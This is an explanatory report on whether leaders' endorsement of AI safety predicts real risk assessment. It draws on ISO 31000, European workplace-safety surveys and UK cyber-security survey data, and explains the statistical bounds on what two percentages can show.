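# Whether executive endorsement of AI safety predicts concrete risk assessment

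## What counts as endorsement, as risk assessment and as prediction?

Executive endorsement of AI safety is a statement, signature or survey answer by which a senior leader indicates that the risks of AI matter to the organisation. Risk assessment is identifying specific risks, estimating their likelihood and severity, and judging them against a stated limit. Regulators, investors and customers seldom see inside a company and often have little except the endorsement to go by. Whether they can infer anything about the company's risk assessment from it is an open question in AI governance. AI developers are few and their record is short, so much of the evidence comes from fields where people have asked the same question for longer, above all workplace safety and cyber security.

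Discussions of the subject often confuse two quantities, the gap and the association. The gap is the difference between the share of organisations that endorse AI safety and the share that assess risk. The association is how much more often organisations assess risk if they endorse AI safety than if they do not. A survey can show a very large gap and still leave the association unknown.

Endorsement predicts assessment if knowing that a firm endorses AI safety changes the odds that it assesses risks, even if the endorsement doesn't cause the assessment. Strictly, the endorsement must also come first, such as a year before the assessment, but most surveys record both on the same day.

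### What an endorsement costs the leader

Endorsements of safety differ greatly in what they require a leader to give up or risk. An answer that requires neither doesn't show whether a leader plans to act, because one who plans to do nothing can give it just as easily as one who means it. Political scientists study this under the term "costly signals". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has applied the idea to AI, describes these as statements or actions for which the sender would suffer political, reputational or monetary losses if they backed down.

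*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes four ways to make a signal costly. A sender can tie their hands with a public commitment, sink a cost at the outset, take on instalments that fall due later, or incur an upfront cost that later conduct can reduce. In Quek's experiments, each mechanism could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs could do so when the cost was low. Credibility concerns whether the audience believes the signal, which is separate from whether the sender follows through.

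Survey answers rank lowest on the scale because a director who ticks "high priority" on an anonymous questionnaire gives up nothing, then or later. They are also the form of endorsement that large surveys can collect most easily.

A public statement is somewhat riskier for a leader, because employees and journalists can quote it back after an accident. But a vague statement constrains the leader only slightly, since hardly any conduct would visibly break a promise to take AI safety seriously.

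A signed pledge gives outsiders a text to hold the signatory to. Several AI companies signed such voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that the public had no way to verify what the companies had done on any commitment except the one on public reporting. A company risks little by breaking a promise when nobody can detect the breach, so a pledge may bind its signatory less than it appears to.

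The next form of endorsement is a written policy. Someone has to draft it and get lawyers to approve it, and staff can later cite it when they challenge their managers. But it only declares intent, so a company can have one without having listed any risks. *Risk Management* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2022), which reproduces the official vocabulary of risk management, defines a risk management policy as a "statement of the overall intentions and direction" of an organisation on the subject.

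The most expensive form is a named owner with a budget, which takes money from some other department every year. In the same vocabulary, this person is the risk owner, who has both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. Such people seem to be scarce in AI, judging by published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies in which twelve AI developers say how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. The study scored only documents, so a company may employ such an officer without mentioning it.

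This order is approximate, because a chief executive who tells shareholders that a profitable launch will wait for test results gives up more than a firm that copies a policy from a template. Still, if endorsement predicts risk assessment at all, the forms that require more sacrifice should predict it better.

### Words and deeds in "management commitment"

The most expensive forms of endorsement begin to overlap with the risk assessment they should predict. For example, a budget for a risk owner is partly a budget for risk assessment. The same problem occurs throughout research on workplace safety, where the usual measure is management commitment, which is broader than endorsement because it includes what managers do as well as what they say.

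*Modeling the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, a study of the oil and gas industry, says managers' commitment to safety can be measured by asking managers directly or by monitoring their behavior. Workers' impressions are another source. *Skills, knowledge and senior managers' demonstrations of safety commitment* quotes Neal and Griffin's 2004 definition of commitment as the extent to which people perceive management as giving safety a high priority.

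These measures can give conflicting results for the same managers. In *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, a study of Indonesian construction, respondents rated management commitment highest of all the dimensions and said project managers treated safety as a top priority and acted quickly to correct problems. They also said the managers' attention was inconsistent and that managers expressed no concern when people ignored safety procedures. A survey with only the question about priorities would have recorded strong commitment and missed these lapses.

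The more serious problem is circularity. *Analyzing the influential factors of process safety culture* lists "identifying and evaluating potential risks" among the forms that commitment can take. If a researcher counts risk assessment as a sign of commitment and then finds that committed firms assess their risks more often, part of the result is risk assessment correlating with itself. Measures of other conduct, such as whether top managers discuss safety at their meetings, are less prone to this problem, but they are still measures of conduct, so results based on them do not automatically apply to a chief executive's speech.

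Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) notes that ISO standards define senior management by rank and authority, while the research tends to define it by function, such as setting policy or allocating resources. A "management" respondent may therefore be a chief executive in one study and a site manager in another.

### The steps of a risk assessment

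*Risk management* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as ISO 31000, gives the most general account of how to assess a risk, covering any organisation and any kind of risk. It provides guidelines, and companies cannot be certified for following them. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and has since marked it for revision.

Before assessing risks, the organisation sets its risk criteria. It decides how much and what type of risk it may take, and how it will measure likelihood and consequences. It can revise the criteria later, but it needs some from the start to judge whether a risk is too high.

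In the first step, identification, the organisation finds, recognises and describes its risks, including their sources, the events that could follow, the causes and the consequences. ISO recommends listing risks whether or not the organisation controls their source, which matters for a company that buys its AI from someone else.

The next step is risk analysis, in which analysts estimate the size of each risk from its likelihood and consequences. They also consider how well existing controls work and how confident they are in their estimates. They can use numbers or descriptive grades, so an assessment doesn't have to include a numerical probability. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and suggests combining several techniques in such cases.

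In evaluation, the organisation compares the result of the analysis with its criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may do nothing further, keep its existing controls, look for ways to reduce the risk, study it more, or reconsider its objectives. It should record the outcome and have someone at the appropriate level validate it. Reducing the risk, which ISO calls treatment, is a later step, so a firm can assess a risk well and then fail to deal with it. Firms also install safeguards without first working out what they are for.

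Writers on AI use these words less consistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) stays close to ISO and treats risk analysis as an estimate of likelihood and severity, which is used later to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "risk assessment" only for what ISO calls risk analysis, and excludes risk identification and risk evaluation. It also warns that "evaluation" in AI can simply mean testing a model.

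The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists model evaluations and red-teaming among the methods for analysing and evaluating risk. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack a company's systems as an adversary would, to find their weaknesses. A test score from either method is an input that becomes part of a risk assessment, on ISO's definition, when someone connects it to a harm and compares the result with a limit.

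Suppose a furniture retailer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. One entry in its list of risks might read as follows.

| Part of the entry | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Limit, set before launch | Wrong answers may cost no more than 5 customers a month their refund. |
| Identification | The chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a sofa, when the shop allows 30. Cause: old help pages are still among the texts that the chatbot draws on. Those harmed: customers who miss the real deadline. |
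| Analysis | Staff put 500 past refund questions to the chatbot, and it gave the wrong deadline in 10 cases, or 2%. At 4,000 refund questions a month, that makes 80 wrong answers. If one customer in four acts on the answer, 20 lose a refund, at about £150 each. |
| Evaluation | 20 a month is above the limit of 5. The risk is unacceptable as things stand. |
| Owner | The head of customer service, who reports back within 30 days. |

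Ten errors in 500 questions are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to about 4%. Even at 1%, ten customers a month would lose a refund, twice the limit, so the verdict holds. The verdict depends more on the guess that one in four customers acts on a wrong answer, so that is the number for the retailer to check. With 80 wrong answers, the retailer would be within its limit if no more than one customer in sixteen acted on them.

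The statement "We take AI safety seriously" contains nothing like this to dispute, because it doesn't specify an event, who might be harmed, or a limit that a test result could exceed. The retailer's chief executive could say it sincerely on launch day with the old help pages still in place.

Surveys rarely collect this much detail. They typically ask whether the organisation carries out risk assessments, so a firm with the entry above counts the same as one that filed a template. For EU-OSHA's *Qualitative post-test evaluation of ESENER*, researchers asked respondents in 90 organisations in five countries how they had understood the 2009 European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks, and most showed a reasonably good understanding of the questions. But a respondent can understand the questions and still have a poor risk assessment.

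### Why two percentages show a gap and no association

Suppose a survey of 100 firms finds that 70 endorse AI safety and 30 assess their risks. British firms' answers about cyber security show a similar gap. We can't tell from the 70% and 30% figures how many firms do both, so we can't conclude that endorsement is hollow or that the 30 firms are the sincere part of the 70.

They do set limits. Write e for the share that endorses and a for the share that assesses. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two groups. Nor can it be so small that the two groups together would need more firms than exist: the number of firms that do at least one of the two things is e + a minus the overlap, and that cannot exceed the whole. Hence

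max(0, e + a − 1) ≤ share doing both ≤ min(e, a).

With e = 0.7 and a = 0.3, the sum e + a − 1 is zero, so the overlap can be anything from 0 to 30 firms. At the upper end, every firm that assesses also endorses:

| Overlap of 30 | Assess | Do not assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Do not endorse | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If endorsement and assessment are independent, the overlap is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 21 firms:

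| Overlap of 21 | Assess | Do not assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Do not endorse | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

And at the lower end no firm does both:

| Overlap of 0 | Assess | Do not assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Do not endorse | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The gap between the share of firms that endorse AI safety and the share that assess risk is 40 points in all three tables, but the association between the two differs greatly. With an overlap of 30, 43% of endorsing firms assess risk and none of the others do. With an overlap of 21, the rate is 30% in both groups, so endorsement has no predictive value. With no overlap, endorsement perfectly predicts that a firm has not assessed risk.

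The same holds for percentages other than 70 and 30. The overlap under independence, e × a, always lies between the two bounds. It is no larger than e or a, because each is at most 1, and it exceeds e + a − 1 by (1 − e)(1 − a), which cannot be negative. Unless one of the shares is 0 or 100%, the actual overlap could be larger or smaller than e × a, so the two percentages alone cannot show whether the association is positive or negative.

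The gap is still informative. In the three tables, the number of firms that endorse without assessing is 40, 49 and 70. When fewer firms assess than endorse, this number cannot be smaller than the gap, so a gap of 40 points establishes that at least 40 firms in 100 endorse without assessing. The gap also limits how useful endorsement can be. Even in the most favourable table, an investor who picks an endorsing firm at random will more often than not pick one that has assessed nothing. She can be sure only about the silent firms, none of which has assessed anything in that table.

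*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) credits bounds of this type for two-by-two tables to a 1953 paper by Duncan and Davis, and notes that they need no assumptions about how the data arose but are generally wide. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives an example from a 2019 American survey. Based only on the share of respondents with credit-card debt and the share with a car loan, the share with both could be anywhere from 0 to 40.6%. Linking each person's answers to the two questions showed that it was 28.0%. Likewise, the overlap between endorsement and assessment can't be known precisely unless somebody publishes the cross-tabulation.

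Researchers who have a two-by-two table of endorsement and risk assessment often report the association as an odds ratio. This is the number of firms that did both times the number that did neither, divided by the product of the other two cells. A value of 1 means independence. If 25 of 100 invented firms did both, 25 did neither, 45 only endorsed and 5 only assessed, the odds ratio would be (25 × 25) / (45 × 5), or about 2.8. But 36% of endorsing firms and 17% of the others would have assessed risk, so endorsing firms would do so about 2.1 times as often, not 2.8 times.

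### What else can produce an association

If the cross-tabulation shows that endorsing firms assess risk more often, that may be enough for prediction. A customer choosing between two suppliers can use endorsement as a sign of assessment without knowing why the two are linked. Anyone who hopes to increase assessments by getting more leaders to endorse AI safety does need to know why, because there are several possible explanations besides endorsement leading to assessment.

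The usual confounder is firm size, which can link endorsement to assessment even when neither affects the other. Large firms have communications departments that produce endorsements and compliance departments that produce assessments, and the two may work independently. Suppose 50 of the 100 firms are large and 50 are small. Of the large firms, 45 endorse and 20 assess; of the small firms, 25 endorse and 10 assess. Suppose also that endorsement makes no difference within either group, so that 40% of large firms and 20% of small firms assess whether or not they endorse. Then 18 large firms and 5 small ones do both. Across the whole sample, 23 of the 70 endorsing firms (33%) assess, against 7 of the other 30 (23%), and the difference of about ten points is due entirely to size. Comparing large firms with large firms and small with small removes this effect.

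A third factor does not always fully explain a link between two things, so one has to check whether the link remains within the groups that factor defines. In the debt survey, Wu and Xiao calculated how much the two debts would overlap if they were unrelated both among people who owned investments and among people who did not. The expected overlap was 21.2%, but the actual overlap was 28.0%, so some link between the debts remained after that comparison.

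Legal duty has a similar effect to size. A law that requires some industries to assess their risks will increase the number of assessments in those industries, and probably the number of leaders who talk about risk. If the law covers every organisation and they all comply, endorsement can't predict which ones assess their risks, because all of them do. An association found where assessment is required by law may therefore be a poor guide to fields where it is voluntary.

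A risk assessment can also lead an executive to endorse AI safety. The furniture retailer's chief executive may have given AI risk no thought until the head of customer service showed her that twenty customers a month stood to lose their refunds. The next survey would record her as a leader who considers AI safety a high priority, at a firm that assesses its risks. A single survey cannot show whether her concern or the assessment came first. Surveying the same firms again a year later would help, as would checking the dates on the documents.

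Finally, the association may come from the questionnaire. In many surveys one person answers for the whole organisation, so the same safety manager reports both whether the leadership cares and whether the firm assesses its risks. A manager who wants the firm to look good will tend to say yes to both questions, and a disgruntled one may say no to both. These answers add firms to the yes-yes and no-no cells of the table, which raises the odds ratio whatever the firms actually do. Researchers can guard against this by asking one person about the endorsement and another for evidence of assessment, or better, by asking to see the assessment.

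## Does management commitment predict risk assessment in workplace safety?

Workplace safety has one of the largest datasets on whether committed managers are more likely to assess risks. The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) has surveyed workplaces across Europe four times since 2009 through its European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks (ESENER). Workplaces whose top managers discuss safety are more likely to report regular risk assessments. However, European law requires employers to assess risks regardless of their managers' views on safety, and the same person usually reports both the discussions and the assessments.

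### The survey and its respondents

ESENER surveys establishments, meaning single workplaces, so two shops of one supermarket chain count separately. According to EU-OSHA's *ESENER 2024 Quality report* (2025), interviewers in 2009 spoke to both managers and employees' safety representatives. Since 2014 they have interviewed one person per workplace, the one who knows most about health and safety there, nearly always by telephone.

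In European surveys, about three-quarters of workplaces report that they assess their risks regularly. Howard, Antczak and Albertsen (2022), in *Third European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks (ESENER 2019)*, put the share at 74% for the 27 current EU countries in 2019 and report little change since 2014. EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises* gives 76% for 2024.

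| Wave | Size of the survey | Countries | Smallest workplaces included | Regular risk assessments, EU-27 | Top management regularly discusses safety, EU-27 (20 or more staff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nearly 36,000 interviews | 31 | 10 staff | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| 2014 | Almost 50,000 workplaces | 36 | 5 staff | About three-quarters | 57% |
| 2019 | 45,420 workplaces | 33 | 5 staff | 74% | 63% |
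| 2024 | 41,458 workplaces | 30 | 5 staff | 76% | Not in the first findings |

The 2009 answers don't belong in the same series because EU-OSHA worded the questions differently. Walters, Wadsworth and Quinlan (2013), in *Analysis of the determinants of workplace occupational safety and health practice*, say that year's question covered regular checks "as part of a risk assessment or similar measure". A manager whose workplace had only routine inspections could have answered yes.

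### The legal duty

The share is high partly because assessment is compulsory. The EU's 1989 Framework Directive on Safety and Health at Work requires employers to assess the risks to their workers, including groups who face particular dangers. Employers must also appoint someone to work on prevention or hire an outside service, and inform, train and consult their workers. In 2024, 87% of workplaces told EU-OSHA that fulfilling the legal obligation was a major reason for managing health and safety. The survey therefore can't show how many workplaces would assess their risks if the law didn't require it.

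A "no" answer also doesn't prove that a workplace has broken the law. The interviewers ask about regular assessments, so a workplace that did one years ago and none since may answer "no". Howard and colleagues warn against reading the results as a measure of compliance.

Among workplaces that didn't regularly assess risks in 2024, 80% gave as a reason that they already knew the hazards, and 78% that they had no major problems. In the 2019 data, workplaces that reported more physical and chemical hazards were more likely to say they already knew them. A manager can therefore skip an assessment because they are aware of the dangers. EU-OSHA also raises the possibility that workplaces without regular assessments, especially the smallest, are less aware of their risks.

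### How the researchers measured commitment

Howard and colleagues treat commitment as what an employer does beyond identifying and assessing risks. Their chapter on it draws on six questions:

- whether the workplace has a document that explains safety responsibilities or procedures
- whether the people who work there can consult it
- whether top management discusses safety
- whether team leaders and line managers receive training in managing safety
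- whether the respondent has had safety training
- whether staff or team meetings cover safety

The question about top management is the closest to executive endorsement, but it is about what managers do in their meetings. None of these questions is about whether leaders think safety is important.

None of the six covers risk assessment, so a link between them and risk assessment isn't circular by construction. Howard and colleagues' broader score for comparing countries combines 20 questions in four parts: risk assessment, commitment, the management of stress and harassment, and worker participation. Correlating the whole score with risk assessment would be circular because risk assessment is part of the score.

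The earlier analyses also used composite scores. EU-OSHA's *Management of occupational safety and health* (2012) examined how safety management in the 2009 wave varied with size, location and sector. Walters and colleagues describe a score from this first round of analyses that is higher for enterprises with more safety management measures. The score probably includes risk assessment, since the Directive rests on that measure. If it does, a correlation between management commitment and the score is partly circular too, and the individual questions are better evidence.

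### How strongly commitment goes with assessment

Howard and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor while holding the others fixed. They found in the 2019 data that discussion of safety by top management was "strongly associated" with regular risk assessments. They do not give a figure for the strength of this association in the main text of their report.

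Howard and colleagues also ran the analysis in the opposite direction from the question here. They treated whether top managers discussed safety as the outcome, and regular risk assessment as one of the possible predictors. This hardly matters for prediction, since the odds ratio of a two-by-two table stays the same when the rows and columns are swapped. The direction does matter a good deal for explaining the link, and they offer explanations in both directions. In their summary, they say that stronger commitment makes regular assessments more likely. Later they suggest that when a workplace has assessments in place, its top managers naturally need to think about the risks those assessments raise.

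It is also unclear which managers counted as committed. Howard and colleagues describe the outcome as regular discussion in some passages and as "regularly or occasionally" in another. In 2019, top managers discussed safety regularly in 63% of workplaces with 20 or more staff and occasionally in 29%. If the wider definition was used, the regression compared those 92% with the few workplaces where managers practically never discussed safety. A strong result would then mostly mean that managers who ignore safety are less likely to have it assessed.

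Even a strong link might not help an inspector much, because so many of these workplaces assess their risks anyway. Suppose that 85% of workplaces with 20 or more staff do so, a figure between the shares that Howard and colleagues give for workplaces with 10 to 49 staff (79%) and with 50 to 249 (91%). Suppose also that the odds of assessment are three times as high where top managers regularly discuss safety. Then about 90% of the workplaces with regular discussion assess their risks, against 76% of the others. An inspector who learns that top managers regularly discuss safety should therefore raise her estimate by about 5 percentage points, and one who learns that they don't should lower hers by about 9.

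Comparisons between countries give weaker evidence that commitment predicts risk assessment. In 2019, Czechia ranked first of 33 countries for regular discussion of safety by top management, at 83%, but was below the EU average for regular risk assessments. Portugal ranked last for discussion, at 42%, but was above the average for assessments. Across all 33 countries, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. Some of the mismatch may arise because smaller workplaces answered only the question about assessments. Differences in national laws and customs could also hide a strong link between commitment and assessment within each country.

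Changes over time also suggest that putting safety on the boardroom agenda is not enough to produce action. Between 2014 and 2019, the share of EU workplaces where top management regularly discussed safety rose by six percentage points, while the share that regularly assessed risks hardly changed. In Lithuania, discussion rose from 48% to 64% and assessments fell from 76% to 59%. Howard and colleagues found no explanation for that fall in their interviews. Employers across the EU also became less likely to take several practical measures against strain injuries. Among workplaces where people lift heavy loads, for example, the share that provided lifting equipment fell from 85% to 77%. Howard and colleagues call it "incongruous" that more discussion had not led to more action. These figures don't show what happened inside any one workplace.

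The size of the link is uncertain, but researchers could measure it with a simple cross-tabulation of discussion against assessment. The answers of individual workplaces are free to use, as EU-OSHA's *ESENER 2024 dataset now available* announces for the latest wave.

### Country, sector and size

Workplace characteristics other than management commitment also distinguish workplaces that assess risks from those that don't. The table uses Howard and colleagues' 2019 figures to compare the groups with the highest and lowest rates of risk assessment in the EU.

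| Factor | Workplaces compared | Share with regular risk assessments | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Romania and Luxembourg | 94% and 42% | 22 |
| Sector | Electricity and gas supply; information and communication | 94% and 61% | 10 |
| Size | 250 or more staff; 5 to 9 staff | 95% and 70% | 8 |

These odds ratios are calculated from the percentages without adjusting for other factors, and comparing extremes makes each factor's effect look as large as possible. The three factors also overlap, because large workplaces are more common in some sectors than in others. Still, someone who knows only that a workplace has 300 staff can be fairly confident that it reports assessing its risks.

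Sector is an obvious confounder because dangerous work gives managers reason to both discuss safety and assess risks. In mining and quarrying, 93% of workplaces reported regular risk assessments, and top management regularly discussed safety in 90% of those with 20 or more staff. In real estate, the figures were 65% and 50%. Howard and colleagues therefore reran their models with country, sector and size included. The links between safety practices typically remained significant, and the added factors improved the models only slightly or, in a few cases, moderately. Country, sector and size are thus unlikely to fully explain the links, though management discussion and risk assessment could still share an unmeasured cause.

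### Worker representatives

Having a health and safety representative had the largest effect of any safety practice that Howard and colleagues tested as a predictor of regular assessment. They report that it raised the "chances" of regular assessments by 203%. In a logistic regression, "chances" normally means odds, so the odds ratio would be about 3.

If 58% of workplaces have a representative, as EU-OSHA found in 2024, and 74% of all workplaces assess risks regularly, an odds ratio of 3 means that about 83% of workplaces with a representative do so, compared with 62% of those without. That difference of about 20 points is considerable. The presence of a representative is also easier to verify than a manager's commitment, because an outsider can ask for the representative's name.

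In many workplaces, having a safety representative may partly reflect management's own commitment. In 2024, 52% of workplaces reported that the employer had selected the representative, and only 38% reported that employees had elected one. The usual interpretation is that workers press their employer from below, since a representative has a reason to ask for the risk assessment and may notice when it is out of date. The law can also explain why a workplace has a representative. Sweden, for instance, requires one in companies with five or more employees, so having one there does not indicate unusual commitment.

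According to Walters and colleagues, a secondary analysis of the 2009 wave found that workplaces that combined worker representation with high management commitment were more likely to report good safety management, both in general and for stress and harassment. This combination was more common in the Nordic countries, Britain and Ireland, where laws gave workers a part in managing safety about 20 years before the Framework Directive.

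This fits the 2019 results, in which representatives and regular assessments were each associated with discussion among top managers. It suggests that commitment is a better sign when someone outside management can hold managers to it. But the 2009 analysis measured safety management as a whole, so it doesn't establish that the combination predicts risk assessment in particular. Countries with a long tradition of worker participation may also have other institutions that encourage both.

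### How much a "yes" means

Reported rates of risk assessment depend on who answers the telephone survey. In 2024, 70.5% of owners, managing directors and site managers said that their workplace carried out regular assessments, compared with 87.6% of managers with specific safety tasks. Chance doesn't explain this 17-point difference, because the margin of error for the full sample is at most half a percentage point before allowing for the survey's design.

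In EU-OSHA's regression on these answers, safety specialists without a management role had 2.6 times the owners' odds of reporting regular assessments, and managers with safety tasks had 1.9 times. A larger share of managers without safety tasks (83.8%) than of owners reported regular assessments, but their odds in the regression were slightly lower, at 0.86 times the owners'. This mismatch is a reason for some caution about the exact ratios.

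The main pattern has an innocent explanation, since specialists know more about assessments than owners do, and a workplace that employs a specialist may well be more careful. But EU-OSHA also warns that respondents may answer the assessment question in a way that makes their employer look good, and it says that no reliable outside benchmark exists for measuring how often they do. The same respondent may also overstate top-level discussion, in which case part of the link between the two answers comes from biased reporting.

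To keep respondents from misunderstanding the questions, EU-OSHA tested the questionnaire before the 2024 wave, first in 47 in-depth interviews in Germany, Poland and Spain, and then in a pilot with 30 interviews in each of the 30 countries. These tests can catch confusing questions, but they don't measure the quality of a workplace's risk assessment.

Many risk assessments are incomplete. In the 2019 wave, 14% of workplaces that assessed their risks and had identified dangerous chemical or biological substances did not routinely cover those substances. Of the workplaces that assessed their risks and used people from outside the payroll, such as agency staff and subcontractors, 47% covered only the people on the payroll. All of these workplaces count as "yes" in the 76% or the 74% figure.

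Many employers also pay outsiders to assess their risks. Spain had the highest share of workplaces doing regular assessments in 2024, at 95%, but the employer's own staff did most of the work in only 6% of Spanish workplaces, compared with 84% in Sweden. An outside expert may well produce a better assessment, and some countries require one by law. But an executive can buy an assessment each year without reading it, so a high national figure may reflect the market for safety services more than executives' interest in safety. Howard and colleagues found that workplaces whose own staff carried out the assessments were more likely to follow other good safety practices.

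### Stress, harassment and digital technology

The survey was set up partly to track what EU-OSHA calls psychosocial risks, meaning work-related stress, violence and harassment. These risks are a useful test because employers have less practice assessing them than machinery, and national rules don't always require employers to assess them. Of the workplaces that assessed risks regularly in 2019, 83% looked at the safety of machines and equipment, 66% at organisational matters such as work schedules and breaks, and 55% at relations between supervisors and employees.

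Employers can attend closely to some risks and neglect others. Regular discussion of safety by top management was most common in mining and quarrying, where 98% of risk assessments covered machines but only 47% covered relations between supervisors and employees. That 47% was the lowest share of any sector, compared with 70% in health and social work. Walters and colleagues report that enterprises with good general safety management also manage psychosocial risks better, but they add that the management of these risks largely lags behind. A leader's record on familiar risks is therefore only a rough guide to how the organisation will treat unfamiliar ones.

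Employers who do more about psychosocial risks tend to find them harder to address. In 2019, 47% of large workplaces that reported such risks said they were more difficult to address than other risks, compared with 16% of the smallest ones. Sweden had the highest share of any country, at 43%. In mining, 40% said psychosocial risks were easier to address than others, although the sector was among the least likely to have action plans for stress or procedures for abuse. Howard and colleagues think that working on these risks gives employers a better understanding of the difficulties. Ranking these employers by confidence would place those who do less above those who do more.

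Of the workplaces that found psychosocial risks harder in 2024, 59% said that people were reluctant to talk openly about them, which makes even identifying the risks, the first step, awkward. Even so, between 2019 and 2024, the share of workplaces with 20 or more staff that had an action plan against stress rose from 33% to 39%, and the share with a procedure for bullying or harassment rose from 45% to 55%. But an employer can adopt a procedure for handling complaints without finding out where bullying is likely, so such a procedure isn't a risk assessment.

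In the 2024 wave, EU-OSHA also asked about digital technology and found that 7% of EU workplaces used machines or computers with artificial intelligence, rising to 21% in information and communication. Risk assessments covered the use of digital technologies in 43% of all workplaces, ranging from 24% in France to 62% in Spain. But "digital technologies" here include ordinary office computers, and the risk that workplaces most often linked to them was prolonged sitting. The 43% could therefore include workplaces that checked only the height of their desks.

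## How often do firms that prioritise cyber security assess their cyber risks?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 72% of UK businesses say cyber security is a high priority for their senior managers, but only 30% carried out a cyber risk assessment in the past year. Between 3% and 42% of the businesses that prioritise cyber security therefore assessed their cyber risks in that year. The figures don't show whether these businesses assess their risks more often than the rest.

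### The survey and its questions

Between August and December 2025, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 registered charities for DSIT, nearly all by telephone. It weighted the answers to represent UK businesses with employees and UK registered charities. Interviewers asked to speak to the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security at each organisation.

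They asked a random half of the sample how high or low a priority cyber security is to their organisation's directors or senior management. Among businesses, 34% answered "very high", 38% "fairly high", 20% "fairly low" and 7% "very low". DSIT adds the first two together to get 72%.

Later in the interview, Ipsos asked every organisation which of six things it had done "over the last 12 months to identify cyber security risks to your organisation". One of the six was "a risk assessment covering cyber security risks". DSIT's published questionnaire defines threat intelligence, another item on the list, for interviewers, but not risk assessment. A "yes" could therefore mean a full list of risks with likelihoods and limits, or perhaps a short conversation with the firm's IT supplier.

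The answers about priority also mean different things in small and large firms. In micro businesses (fewer than ten employees), more than half of the respondents were owners, chief executives or other senior managers describing their own views. In four in ten large businesses, the respondent was an IT director or other IT employee, who may have been describing their superiors' views.

These respondents don't know everything about their firm's security, and 22% couldn't say whether their business had cyber insurance. Almost half of businesses also pay an outside company to handle their cyber security, and that company could have assessed the risks without the respondent knowing. On the other hand, DSIT warns that organisations may give answers that make them look good. Interviewers told respondents to "just say so" if they didn't do the things on the list, to make that easier to admit.

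The survey's response rate, adjusted for unusable and ineligible contacts, was 13%, down from 27% in the last survey before the pandemic. DSIT expects this to have a negligible effect on reliability. But if firms that care about cyber security are more willing to take part in a 24-minute interview, the survey overstates how many firms prioritise cyber security and how many assess their risks.

### What 72% and 30% establish

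Given these figures, the share of businesses that both prioritise cyber security and assess their risks must lie between 2% and 30%.

| | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap if the two are unrelated | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that prioritise and assess | 2% | 22% | 30% |
| Businesses that prioritise without assessing | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Share of prioritising businesses that assess | 3% | 30% | 42% |
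| Share of other businesses that assess | 100% | 30% | 0% |

So at least 42% of businesses, or about 600,000 of the UK's 1.4 million employers, prioritise cyber security but haven't assessed their risks in the past year. Even if sampling error had pushed the two percentages apart by the full margin of error on each, the true gap would still be about 36 points.

The last row of the table leaves open whether prioritising cyber security is associated with assessing cyber risks, although it is hard to believe that every firm whose managers neglect cyber security assesses its cyber risks.

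A small firm can look for its risks without a formal assessment. The other five activities on the list were vulnerability audits, threat intelligence, security monitoring tools, penetration tests (in which staff or contractors try to break in) and tests of staff, such as mock phishing emails. 52% of businesses had done at least one of the six. If doing any of them counts as identifying risks, which is a generous definition, then between 33% and 72% of businesses that prioritise cyber security did so. At least 20% of all businesses had managers who prioritise cyber security but reported none of the six activities.

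Safeguards are much more common than assessments. Of all businesses, 81% have up-to-date malware protection, so at least 51% have it but haven't carried out a cyber risk assessment in the past year. It may well be worth having anyway, but these firms haven't formally checked whether it addresses their main risks.

Naming a board member to be responsible for cyber security takes more effort than calling it a priority, and 31% of businesses have done so. A similar share, 30%, assess their cyber risks, but the two groups could overlap almost entirely or not at all. DSIT adds that some businesses have no formal board, which may lower the 31%.

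Among charities, 60% treat cyber security as a high priority and 27% did a risk assessment. The share that did both could be anywhere from 0 to 27%. So at least 33% of charities prioritise cyber security without having assessed their risks, and at most 45% of the charities that prioritise it have done an assessment.

### Larger firms

Both priority and assessment are more common in larger businesses, which narrows the bounds considerably.

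| Size of business | High priority | Board member responsible | Risk assessment | Share of prioritising businesses that assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 72% | 31% | 30% | 3% to 42% |
| Medium (50 to 249 staff) | 92% | 52% | 62% | 59% to 67% |
| Large (250 or more staff) | 100% | 68% | 72% | 72% |

A clear majority of medium and large businesses that prioritise cyber security therefore assess their risks. But the bounds are narrow only because nearly every firm of this size calls cyber security a high priority. All of the 76 large businesses that Ipsos asked did so, which leaves no others to compare them with, and the answer doesn't help identify the 72% that assess their risks. Among medium businesses, all or none of the 8% that don't prioritise cyber security could assess their risks, so the association between priority and assessment is unknown. A customer who wants to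 know whether a supplier assesses its cyber risks would learn more from its number of employees than from its managers' declared priorities.

Other answers from medium businesses also cast doubt on what they mean by "priority". While 92% say cyber security is a high priority for their senior management, only 70% update senior managers on it at least once a year, down from 78% the year before. At least 22% of medium businesses therefore say it is a high priority but don't give senior managers even a yearly update. Some of these businesses update them only when there is a breach or attack.

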